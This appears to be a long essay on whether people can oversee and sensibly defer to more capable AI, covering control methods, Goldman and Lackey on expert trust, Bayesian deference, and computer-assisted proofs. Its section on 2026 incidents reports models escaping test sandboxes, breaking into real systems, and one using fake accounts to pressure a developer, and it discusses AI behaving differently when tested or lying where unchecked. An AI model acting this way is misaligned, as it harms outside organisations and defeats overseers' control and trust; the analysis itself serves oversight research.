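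Suppose an institution has three checks, each with a 20% chance of missing a serious abuse. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they always fail together, all three will miss it 20% of the time, or 25 times as often, though the institution could look just as well protected on paper.

Rost evaluates the imagined authority on six requirements and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions may fix two of these. For example, several AI systems could check each other, so that a single failure wouldn't be catastrophic. He thinks the other two need new political theory. They require rulers to give reasons that citizens can assess, and citizens to be able to contest the rulers' decisions. It isn't clear what either would mean if citizens could never understand the reasons.

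He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In a 2016 case, a Wisconsin court let judges use a program that estimated how likely offenders were to reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The method was a fairly simple statistical model, so disclosure would have fixed most of the problem. Disclosure wouldn't help with a decision that depended on ideas humans can't grasp. But as with cognitive closure, anyone who claims that a particular decision is of this kind should have to show it.

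Rost considers the objection that he rigged the test by applying democratic standards to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get varied results under the same standards, so not everything fails them. That is a fair answer, but his definition of a "radical" capability gap raises a more serious version of the problem. He calls a gap radical when it undermines the checks that work today, which makes it true by definition that radical gaps undermine checks. The argument doesn't show how large a gap would have to be to do this.

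His point about checks failing together holds despite this objection. It applies well before superintelligence, for example to a company whose auditors, managers and regulators all rely on the same AI to report on the company's systems. But his requirements concern whether people should accept an authority as well as whether they could control it, and a king who is easy to depose may still have no right to rule.

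### Does control require superior intelligence?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better technology. If AI's greater ability threatens people by giving it power, people can limit that power without needing to understand or match the ability.

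People who think such control is possible list many methods besides having a person approve every action, including audits, monitoring, limits on access and devices that stop a system when it malfunctions. They agree that if a person must approve everything, usually either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a faster, less safe competitor. Most of the other methods came from ordinary engineering, where people routinely control machines that are stronger or faster than they are.

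It seems that a less capable party can control a more capable one if the stronger party's advantage doesn't help it escape. A prison guard can hold a brilliant mathematician because being good at mathematics doesn't get a prisoner through a wall. But if the prisoner is also better than the guard at tasks such as finding a way out or talking the guard into opening the door, the guard will struggle to hold him. People also want to use an AI's work in the outside world, so they can't simply keep the AI isolated.

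Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on a prediction that in most fields, neither AI alone nor people assisted by AI will have a large advantage over the other. Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

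The evidence since then is mixed but mostly unfavourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI has also outperformed people in parts of mathematics, which makes chess look less exceptional. When AI is better than people at a task, people using its help often do worse than the AI alone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving a small bonus to charity doesn't test whether people will act against their interests, because people do it voluntarily. So their prediction about persuasion isn't refuted, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

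AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that people can manage the risks through control without alignment. For present systems, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because limits on what a machine can do are useful whatever its goals, and they are more likely to hold if it isn't trying to evade them. The two sides differ mainly about what happens when the machine becomes better than people at finding weaknesses in those limits.

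### Limits that apply to every mind

A superintelligence would still face limits. One is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors that makes a pinball's path unpredictable. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, gives the example of weather simulations. After about ten days, they do worse than a guess based on the place's usual weather.

More intelligence helps surprisingly little in forecasting systems where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. Beyond a certain point, uncertainty at the scale of atoms prevents further improvement.

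Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. Stories about all-knowing machines tend to ignore this limit. When a task is close to impossible, even a far more capable party can't be much better at it than a less capable one.

A manipulator can succeed without precise forecasts. A con artist doesn't know what his victim will say next, so he adjusts to what she says. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment shifted people's opinions on average without predicting anyone's thoughts. A plan that depends on fifty uncertain steps would fail because of chaos, but a machine can make a new plan after each step, as people do. Chaos also limits the overseers, who can't foresee all the effects of a plan they approve.

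### What went wrong in 2026?

Several AI models got into real computer systems in 2026 while developers were testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents involving Claude.

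Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took several unauthorised actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that these included using fake accounts to pressure a real software developer.

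Most of this was more ordinary than superior minds escaping inferior ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The table separates the kinds of failure.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What would have helped |
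|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting connected Anthropic's tests to the internet | Ordinary human error | A careful check of the settings |
| Claude did harmful things to complete its task | A fault in what the model had learned to do | Better training |
| OpenAI's models got out through a flaw that nobody had known about | Partly a capability gap, at finding software flaws | Overseers who were better at finding such flaws |
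| Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant records | Too many records for people to read | More time, or a more reliable search |

Only the last two have much to do with human cognitive limits, and neither involves an idea that people can't understand. Human experts also find unknown software flaws, though more slowly. People could see what Claude had done once somebody found the right records.

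Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Human limits are clearer here because both organizations have far more evidence than the public does and still can't agree. Outsiders therefore shouldn't be very sure of either explanation.

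People can also keep control by refusing to release a model. A company doesn't have to understand a whole model to shelve it for failing the company's own safety tests. It only has to be willing to act on the results. But this wouldn't stop an unsafe model that passed the tests.

Anthropic's search for further incidents is a measurable example of the limits of human oversight. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests. At ten minutes each, one person working full-time would need almost 12 years to read them, so Anthropic used an AI agent, which missed the set of records containing the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, which would take one person about 40,000 years to read. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

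The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is good evidence that the method can recognise similar cases. But nobody could read all the records that Claude had cleared, so anyone who believes there was no fifth incident is partly relying on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

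## When should people trust a more capable intelligence over themselves?

Anthropic relied on Claude because nobody could read 481 million records. Patients rely on doctors for a similar reason, and philosophers since Plato have asked how they can do so sensibly. A patient who knew enough medicine to test a doctor would hardly need one. In the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

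The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less gloomy. He considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, and who can't use her own opinions on the subject to test them. She may still have five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
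3. what qualified judges think of the two experts, including any degrees or licences
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman was writing about human experts in fields that other people had mastered. Some of this evidence becomes much weaker when the expert is a machine and no human has mastered the field.

### What the novice has left

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well informed. It is very weak evidence of expertise in an AI, because a language model can write a fluent answer to any objection in seconds.

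A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is at least partly independent of the first. Suppose two physicists are each right 80% of the time, and a novice has no idea of the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the first physicist says yes, she should be 80% sure. If the second reaches the same answer independently, she should be about 94% sure. But if the second is a follower who repeats whatever the first one thinks, she should stay at 80%. Goldman proves that even a follower who sometimes dissents adds no support by agreeing, as long as he is no more likely to dissent when the leader is wrong than when the leader is right.

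Agreement among ten copies of one AI model adds little evidence, much like agreement among ten devoted followers of the same person. Agreement among different models may not be much better, since the juries of AI models described earlier gained almost nothing from their extra members.

An AI's closest equivalent to a credential such as a medical degree is its score on tests that people set. But people can set a test only if they can recognise the right answers. For questions where they can't, other AI systems may be the only available examiners.

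Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. A user can similarly learn which company sells an AI and how it makes money, but will find it much harder to learn what the AI's training has led it to pursue.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and they also apply best to machines. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists could assess it today, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. If someone keeps making such predictions and keeps being right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they know something she doesn't. The same goes for an AI whose drugs cure people, since it is unlikely to have picked them from thousands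 of possible drugs by luck.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem of how novices can choose between disagreeing experts. It agrees with Goldman that novices have little chance of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves. A novice with no track records to go on may have to stay undecided.

### How far does a record reach?

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, a woman is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

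(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

So she should usually accept its answer. But the 95% comes from questions that somebody could check. On questions nobody can check, the AI might be right only half the time. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions in each case.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 350 |
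| Only the AI right | 285 | 150 |
| Only the woman right | 35 | 350 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 150 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 0.89 | 0.30 |

In the second case she should back herself, although the AI's record looks the same to her in both.

Developers can train a model to be right on questions with known answers, but on other questions they often have to rely on people's approval, which a model can win with answers that only look right. A model's record on questions with known answers is then weak evidence of how reliable it is on the rest.

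However, the figure of 0.30 assumes that the woman is still right 70% of the time on questions nobody can check. She may do worse on those questions too, and she has no record on them either. If both are right only half the time, a disagreement gives her no reason to prefer either answer. Her choice should depend on which of them is more reliable on the question at hand, just as a robot has reason to wait for a person's decision only if the person makes fewer mistakes.

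She may not know whether the AI's record carries over. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 20% chance that the AI is only guessing, the AI is right in about 72% of disagreements. That still favours the AI, but by much less. The disagreement is also weak evidence against the AI, because she would disagree more often with one that was guessing, so her estimate of the chance that it is guessing should rise from 20% to about 28%.

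### Competence and honesty

An AI can be right on half of yes-or-no questions for two different reasons. It may be guessing, or it may work out the right answer 95% of the time but report its answer only half the time and give the opposite otherwise. The second AI is very competent, but its answers are no more useful than a coin toss, and making it more competent wouldn't help.

Competence and honesty are separate grounds for trust, and a good record is better evidence of competence than of honesty. An accountant who embezzles may have a perfect record on every account the auditors check. Similarly, a dishonest AI would have most reason to tell the truth where people can check and to lie where they can't. Even one lie in 1,000 answers could do great harm if it was about whether to give the AI control of a power grid.

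None of this shows that AI systems are dishonest, but *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that training difficulties make it plausible that highly persuasive systems won't be reliably truthful. If they aren't, people would find their false answers as convincing as their true ones.

### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

A person with good evidence that an AI is both competent and honest still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

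Raz's main argument is about track records. In the example above, the woman would get 950 of 1,000 questions right if she always accepted the AI's answer. If she instead kept her own answer in a quarter of their disagreements, with no particular skill at choosing which, she would get only about 888 right, so giving her own opinion even this much weight would lose her about 62 correct answers.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time. People try to guess each flash and choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are no better than chance. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

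Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the opposing "total evidence" view, on which an expert's testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, who advise the jurors but don't tell them what verdict to reach. Lackey points out that someone could give the expert's opinion enough weight to outweigh everything else every time, and would then do as well as the rats without setting any reasons aside. That person could do better by overruling the expert only when they knew the expert was wrong. For example, if the woman recognised 20 of the 35 cases where only she was right, and overruled the AI only in those, she would get 970 questions right.

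This is logically correct, but it helps only if people can recognise those cases, and the experiments on combining human and AI answers suggest that doing so is hard. Someone who can't tell which disagreements she is right about will find it hard to do better than following Raz's advice.

Preemption has trouble with outrageous advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that the patient may then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only recognize the advice as outrageous by using what she already knows about pills, which is the evidence she was supposed to set aside. In *Preemptive Authority*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann responds that laypeople can use reasons from outside the expert's field, such as noticing that other authorities disagree or that the expert has contradicted himself. *Expertise and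 Authority* (2019) also defends a version of the authority view against Lackey's criticisms.

Grundmann's reply defends preemption against some absurd cases, but he seems to concede part of Lackey's point, because the patient has to keep evaluating the authority. The reply also works less well for a far more capable AI, because the other authorities might share the AI's mistakes and the AI might be very good at not contradicting itself.

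In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey also criticises preemption for how it handles experts who prey on the people who trust them, an objection especially relevant to dishonest authorities. A victim of such an expert needs her own sense that something is wrong, but under preemption she has to set it aside when deciding what to believe.

Lackey's alternative has a weakness when the adviser is an AI. She says that even people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains things clearly and listens well. Those are good qualities in an adviser, but a language model can have them whether or not its advice is true, so people who chose AI advisers this way would be selecting partly for a pleasant manner.

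### Experts and gurus

How much weight an adviser's opinion deserves also depends on what the adviser knows. In Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), treating someone as an expert means adopting her probabilities. If the weather forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, so do you. Deferring this way makes sense only if she has all your information and is at least as good at interpreting it.

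Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't copy her figure, but you can still trust her judgement by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. The word usually suggests blind obedience, but Elga uses it for a more careful kind of trust than treating someone as an expert.

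A patient may know that she stopped taking her tablets in March, while the AI recommending her treatment lacks that information. She can often tell the AI and ask again. This is harder when she doesn't realise that a fact matters, or can't put what she knows into words.

Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster predicted that it would rain aubergines, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you can recognise one.

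For partial deference, he proposes that you estimate, before considering the question, how likely you would be to be right if a disagreement like this one arose. Your confidence after the disagreement should match that estimate. The calculation with 95% and 70% follows this rule. The estimate depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you and a friend are splitting a modest restaurant bill, and you calculate $28 each while she calculates $280, you can reasonably favour your own figure, because answers that look absurd to you are usually wrong. That reason would not apply to an AI whose absurd-looking answers had usually turned out to be right.

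Elga's rule also forbids judging an AI's reliability by assuming who is right in each disagreement. Someone who assumes that she is right whenever she and an AI disagree will collect a long list of its supposed errors, and may conclude that it is unreliable without having checked any of its answers. Someone who always sides with the AI can build up an equally worthless record in its favour.

### Deferring to an adviser who has doubts

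Copying all of an adviser's probabilities leads to a contradiction if the adviser is modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions deserve deference. Suppose an AI gives rain a 60% chance but isn't certain that 60% is its best estimate. A person who learns that 60% is its best estimate is certain of that. If she also copies all the AI's opinions, she has to share its doubt, so she would be both certain and uncertain of the same thing.

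In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and colleagues point out that the popular way of avoiding this contradiction is too permissive, because it lets people defer to someone they regard as an anti-expert. They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of your own. In the usual notation, you defer to an AI if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

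E_you(*X* | E_AI(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

E is an estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and the vertical bar means "given that". So if you learn only that the AI's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should also be at least *t*.

For example, let *X* be the months of healthy life that an operation would add, negative if it would do harm. If a patient learns that the AI's estimate is at least 6, she should expect at least 6 months too. With the threshold *t* set to 0, she expects the operation to help whenever the AI does, so she is happy to let it choose. She doesn't have to match its exact figure, and the AI can have doubts about its own judgment. Dorst and colleagues prove that people defer in this way exactly when they always expect the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than their own.

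This standard is demanding because it covers every quantity. Many people would trust an AI's estimate of how long they will live but not its estimate of how much they would enjoy those years. The formula also concerns the AI's actual estimates, but a patient sees only what it reports. If it might be lying, she could meet the condition and still be wrong to do what it recommends.

### Can a machine be an authority?

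Philosophers have recently asked whether an AI can be an epistemic authority, which is roughly someone whose better position to know gives others reason to believe them. Rico Hauswald examined the case for "artificial epistemic authorities" in a 2025 article. Citing Hauswald, Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems qualify, provided that authority depends on reliability and doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate.

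Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority must be both able and prepared to help you learn what you want to know, and you must correctly believe that it is. Being able means being competent, while being prepared includes much of what people mean by honesty. An AI that knew everything about medicine but misled its users wouldn't be an authority for them.

Others object that machines can't be held accountable for what they say. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a widely accepted view that scientists have to trust as well as rely on each other, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable.

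We rely on thermometers without holding them accountable, so a model's lack of accountability can't be a reason to ignore its accurate answers. But accountability also gives people evidence of honesty. Patients have some reason to believe a doctor because she can lose her licence for lying. A model has no licence, and it isn't clear that the prospect of retraining would deter it from lying in the same way. Its developer can be sued, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

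*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI can have genuine expertise and opposes a duty to rely on highly accurate systems. The first claim doesn't settle the second. If a system reads scans more accurately than a doctor, she has a reason to take its reading seriously, even if it isn't a genuine expert. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) considers whether concepts such as testimony should change to fit AI, though this may matter less to patients than to philosophers.

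In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe language models as agents that pursue knowledge on their own and shape what everyone else knows. Such influence could undermine Goldman's second kind of evidence, agreement among experts, even when the experts are human. If three doctors agree because they all consulted the same model, a patient should count their agreement as only one opinion.

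Lange proposes deferring to a reliable AI by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference in four situations: the question is outside the field in which people have tested the AI, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. These are sensible rules for a system that reads X-rays. For a far more capable AI, the first rule would prevent deference on most questions whose answers nobody can check. That may be the right result, but it means giving up much of what people hoped to gain from the AI.

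### Does humility demand deference?

If humility means owning one's limitations, it seems to demand deference. A person who knows that an AI makes far fewer mistakes than she does, but still trusts her own judgment over the AI's, resembles the associate dean who blamed his staff for his own bad budgets. Hardwig wrote that rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself". Thinking harder can even make things worse. Lackey rejects preemption but offers a good example in its favour. Someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism might do better to take a perceptive colleague's word, because the reasoning she would use to weigh his opinion may itself be sexist.

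Deferring completely to an AI also requires confidence in one's own judgement. Someone who believes whatever an AI tells her is assuming that it is competent, that it is honest and that its track record covers questions like hers. She has to judge all this with the same fallible mind she doesn't trust to answer the question. If she is humble about her ability to choose an adviser, it therefore seems that she shouldn't surrender her judgement altogether.

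A defender of deference can reply that doubting the AI doesn't make a person's own opinion any better. In the example above, the woman who thought there was a 20% chance that the AI was guessing still had good reason to accept its answer. This reply seems right when she can only choose between two answers. But often she can also wait, ask for a proof, or take a smaller, reversible step, and her doubts are a good reason to do one of those when a mistake would be serious.

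A more practical objection is that people who always defer may lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. Lackey warns that someone who later rejects an authority could find she has missed years of evidence and argument. There is some evidence of lost skill in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop.

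Lange thinks his account protects against this because users have to stay alert for reasons to overrule the AI. But staying alert isn't practice, and a doctor who overrules the AI twice a year won't learn much from it. People can also practise a skill without letting the results decide anything. Chess players still train for years, though none of them would trust their own judgement over a good program's. A doctor could read each scan before seeing the AI's verdict and then accept the verdict, but this would take time that the hospital may have bought the AI to save.

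The objection from autonomy is that people who let an AI settle what they believe no longer run their own lives, even if everything they believe is true. One reply is that choosing an adviser is also an exercise of autonomy, and that a patient doesn't lose hers by accepting a surgeon's diagnosis. This is convincing about diagnoses, but less so about what to want. A woman deciding whether to leave her job and start a business could accept an AI's estimate that such businesses fail 60% of the time, but she has evidence the AI lacks about how much failure would bother her.

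An AI might eventually predict a person's regrets better than she can, but nobody could check its predictions about the life she turned down. She could use its estimates and make the decision herself, but if the AI chooses which estimates to mention, it may have made most of the decision for her.

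## What can scientific practice teach about working beyond one mind's limits?

Someone who bases a decision on an AI's estimates relies on work she hasn't checked, as scientists do every day. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", John Hardwig argued that experts have to trust each other much as laypeople trust experts.

His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long charmed particles last before they decay. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, so nobody could have done it alone within a career. The experiment also needed more kinds of expertise than any one physicist had, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at some of the numbers.

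Philosophers commonly hold that knowing something requires having good evidence for it, and none of the 99 physicists had all the evidence for their result. Hardwig concluded that either the group knows the result although no member does, or a person can know something through evidence that only other people have. Otherwise, nobody knows the result, and nobody knows most of modern science either.

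In Hardwig's example, though, somebody understood each part of the experiment. A physicist who doubted a number could ask the colleague responsible for it. An AI's result may have parts that no human understands, so there may be nobody to ask except the AI.

### Being wrong in public

Most scientists accept some form of fallibilism, the view that any belief could turn out to be false, however good the evidence. A fallibilist can still be very confident. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who named the view in the nineteenth century, compared good reasoning to a cable of many thin fibres, which holds even if several of them snap, rather than a chain, which fails if one link breaks.

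The physicist Jean Perrin used this kind of argument to convince most of the remaining doubters that atoms exist. He collected more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. They gave similar answers, so a mistake in one of them would hardly have mattered.

Scientists can correct a weak piece of evidence or reasoning only if somebody reports the weakness. In 2021 the psychologists Rink Hoekstra and Simine Vazire argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that scientists praise intellectual humility while their journals mostly reward the opposite. They recommend that researchers state the main limitations in the abstract, avoid exaggerating how new the work is, and describe conflicting evidence fairly. They also recommend that researchers show how uncertain their results are and draw only conclusions that hold up despite the limitations they list. Many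 papers mention a small or unusual sample near the end but don't take it into account in their conclusions.

Hoekstra and Vazire think peer reviewers could do the most to change this, by rewarding authors who point out flaws in their own work. At present, doing so may only give reviewers reasons to reject the paper.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project tested how often researchers publicly admit their errors. Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to describe their own published findings that they no longer believed because of mistakes for which they took responsibility. The invitation was open to the whole field, but the resulting paper, published in 2021, included only 13 statements.

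The team also ran an anonymous survey of 316 researchers from several disciplines. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but only about 17% of those had said so publicly, which is roughly 24 people, or one in 13 respondents. Some of those who hadn't thought the finding had attracted too little attention to be worth correcting, and some worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings.

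The sample wasn't random, and people who care about errors may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, it seems we can't rely on researchers to admit their mistakes, and have to give other people the means and the motive to find them. An official who now doubts an AI system she approved last year has much the same reasons to keep quiet.

### Two proofs that needed a computer

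Long before AI could write such proofs, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe proofs that nobody could fully check by hand. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

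In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem with a computer:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours. Then there must be a smallest such map.
2. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed, mostly by hand, that every such map contains at least one of them.
3. Their computer showed, in more than 1,000 hours of calculation, that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

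So there is no such map.

The computer made many mathematicians uneasy, but the part people had done by hand, hundreds of pages of diagrams, was also hard to trust. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40% of it and found a mistake, which Appel and Haken fixed.

Mathematicians accepted the proof gradually. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the original, gave up, and found it easier to write their own. Their proof used the same general approach but needed only 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the computer's part, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

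The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no packing of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They showed epistemic humility by stating how confident they were and which part they hadn't been able to check. The journal published the main paper in 2005.

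Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he started a project to write a formal proof. He expected it to take about 20 years of work, and he and his collaborators finished it in August 2014. The formal proof settled the question because software could do the tedious checking that had exhausted the referees.

Hales already understood his argument and needed the formal proof to convince everyone else. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians now use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow.

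| | First complete proof | Wait for a formal proof | Did anyone understand the argument at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | 29 years | Yes, apart from the computer's individual cases |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 16 years | Yes, apart from the computer's calculations |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | None | Only in outline |

### Can grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

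Games are a good place to test whether people can learn from a more capable intelligence, because it is easy to tell whether a player has improved. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched it for chess knowledge that human players lacked.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that went with choosing one plan over another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They discarded concepts that human games reflected about as well as AlphaZero's games did, and concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn from example positions. Then they tested some of the remaining concepts on four top grandmasters. Each player tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same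 concepts.

All four players did better on the new positions. Nobody had explained the concepts in words, so they had to work out from examples what AlphaZero was doing. This is evidence that people can learn something from a stronger mind even when nobody can state what it knows.

However, the experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so luck or practice may account for some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues had also selected concepts that a weaker player could learn, which excluded those that were hardest to teach. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The four players were also among the best in the world, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions.

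A much larger study looked at Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program stronger than any human to compare each move with the alternatives. They found that the players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the records, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

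A program judged how good the moves were, so players who just copied programs would also have scored well. A copied move could also count as new if no professional had played it before. The study shows that people played better after AlphaGo, though still not as well as the programs. It is therefore weaker evidence that they understood why the moves were good.

People have also learned where a stronger player is weak. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. This revealed that KataGo often failed to detect when its opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with them, learned the technique. In 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. He could exploit this one weakness without understanding most of what made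 the program strong, but he had needed another program to find it.

### Simpler proofs within two days

In October 2026 computer scientists received an AI result that they could simplify almost immediately. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows by at least some fixed factor with each extra variable.

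OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version in Lean, and Anthropic released its own proof. The website hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and adds "Human understanding: some parts".

Within two days of OpenAI's release, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the fastest method, and recommends starting with O'Donnell's to understand the proof. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already drawn a further consequence from the result. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. He relied on his colleagues and on Lean, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on each other.

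A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say the main ideas are their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalise their sketches. So they used one AI to help them understand what another had found. Their reliance on ChatGPT matters less than it might, because other experts can check 18 pages without trusting it.

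The result is a striking example of a theorem whose value depends on understanding. For *n* variables, the time OpenAI's method needs is roughly 2 raised to the power

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the formula's omitted constants, the new exponent falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, so the method is unlikely to solve real problems faster. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

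### Reading guides to the Riemann proof

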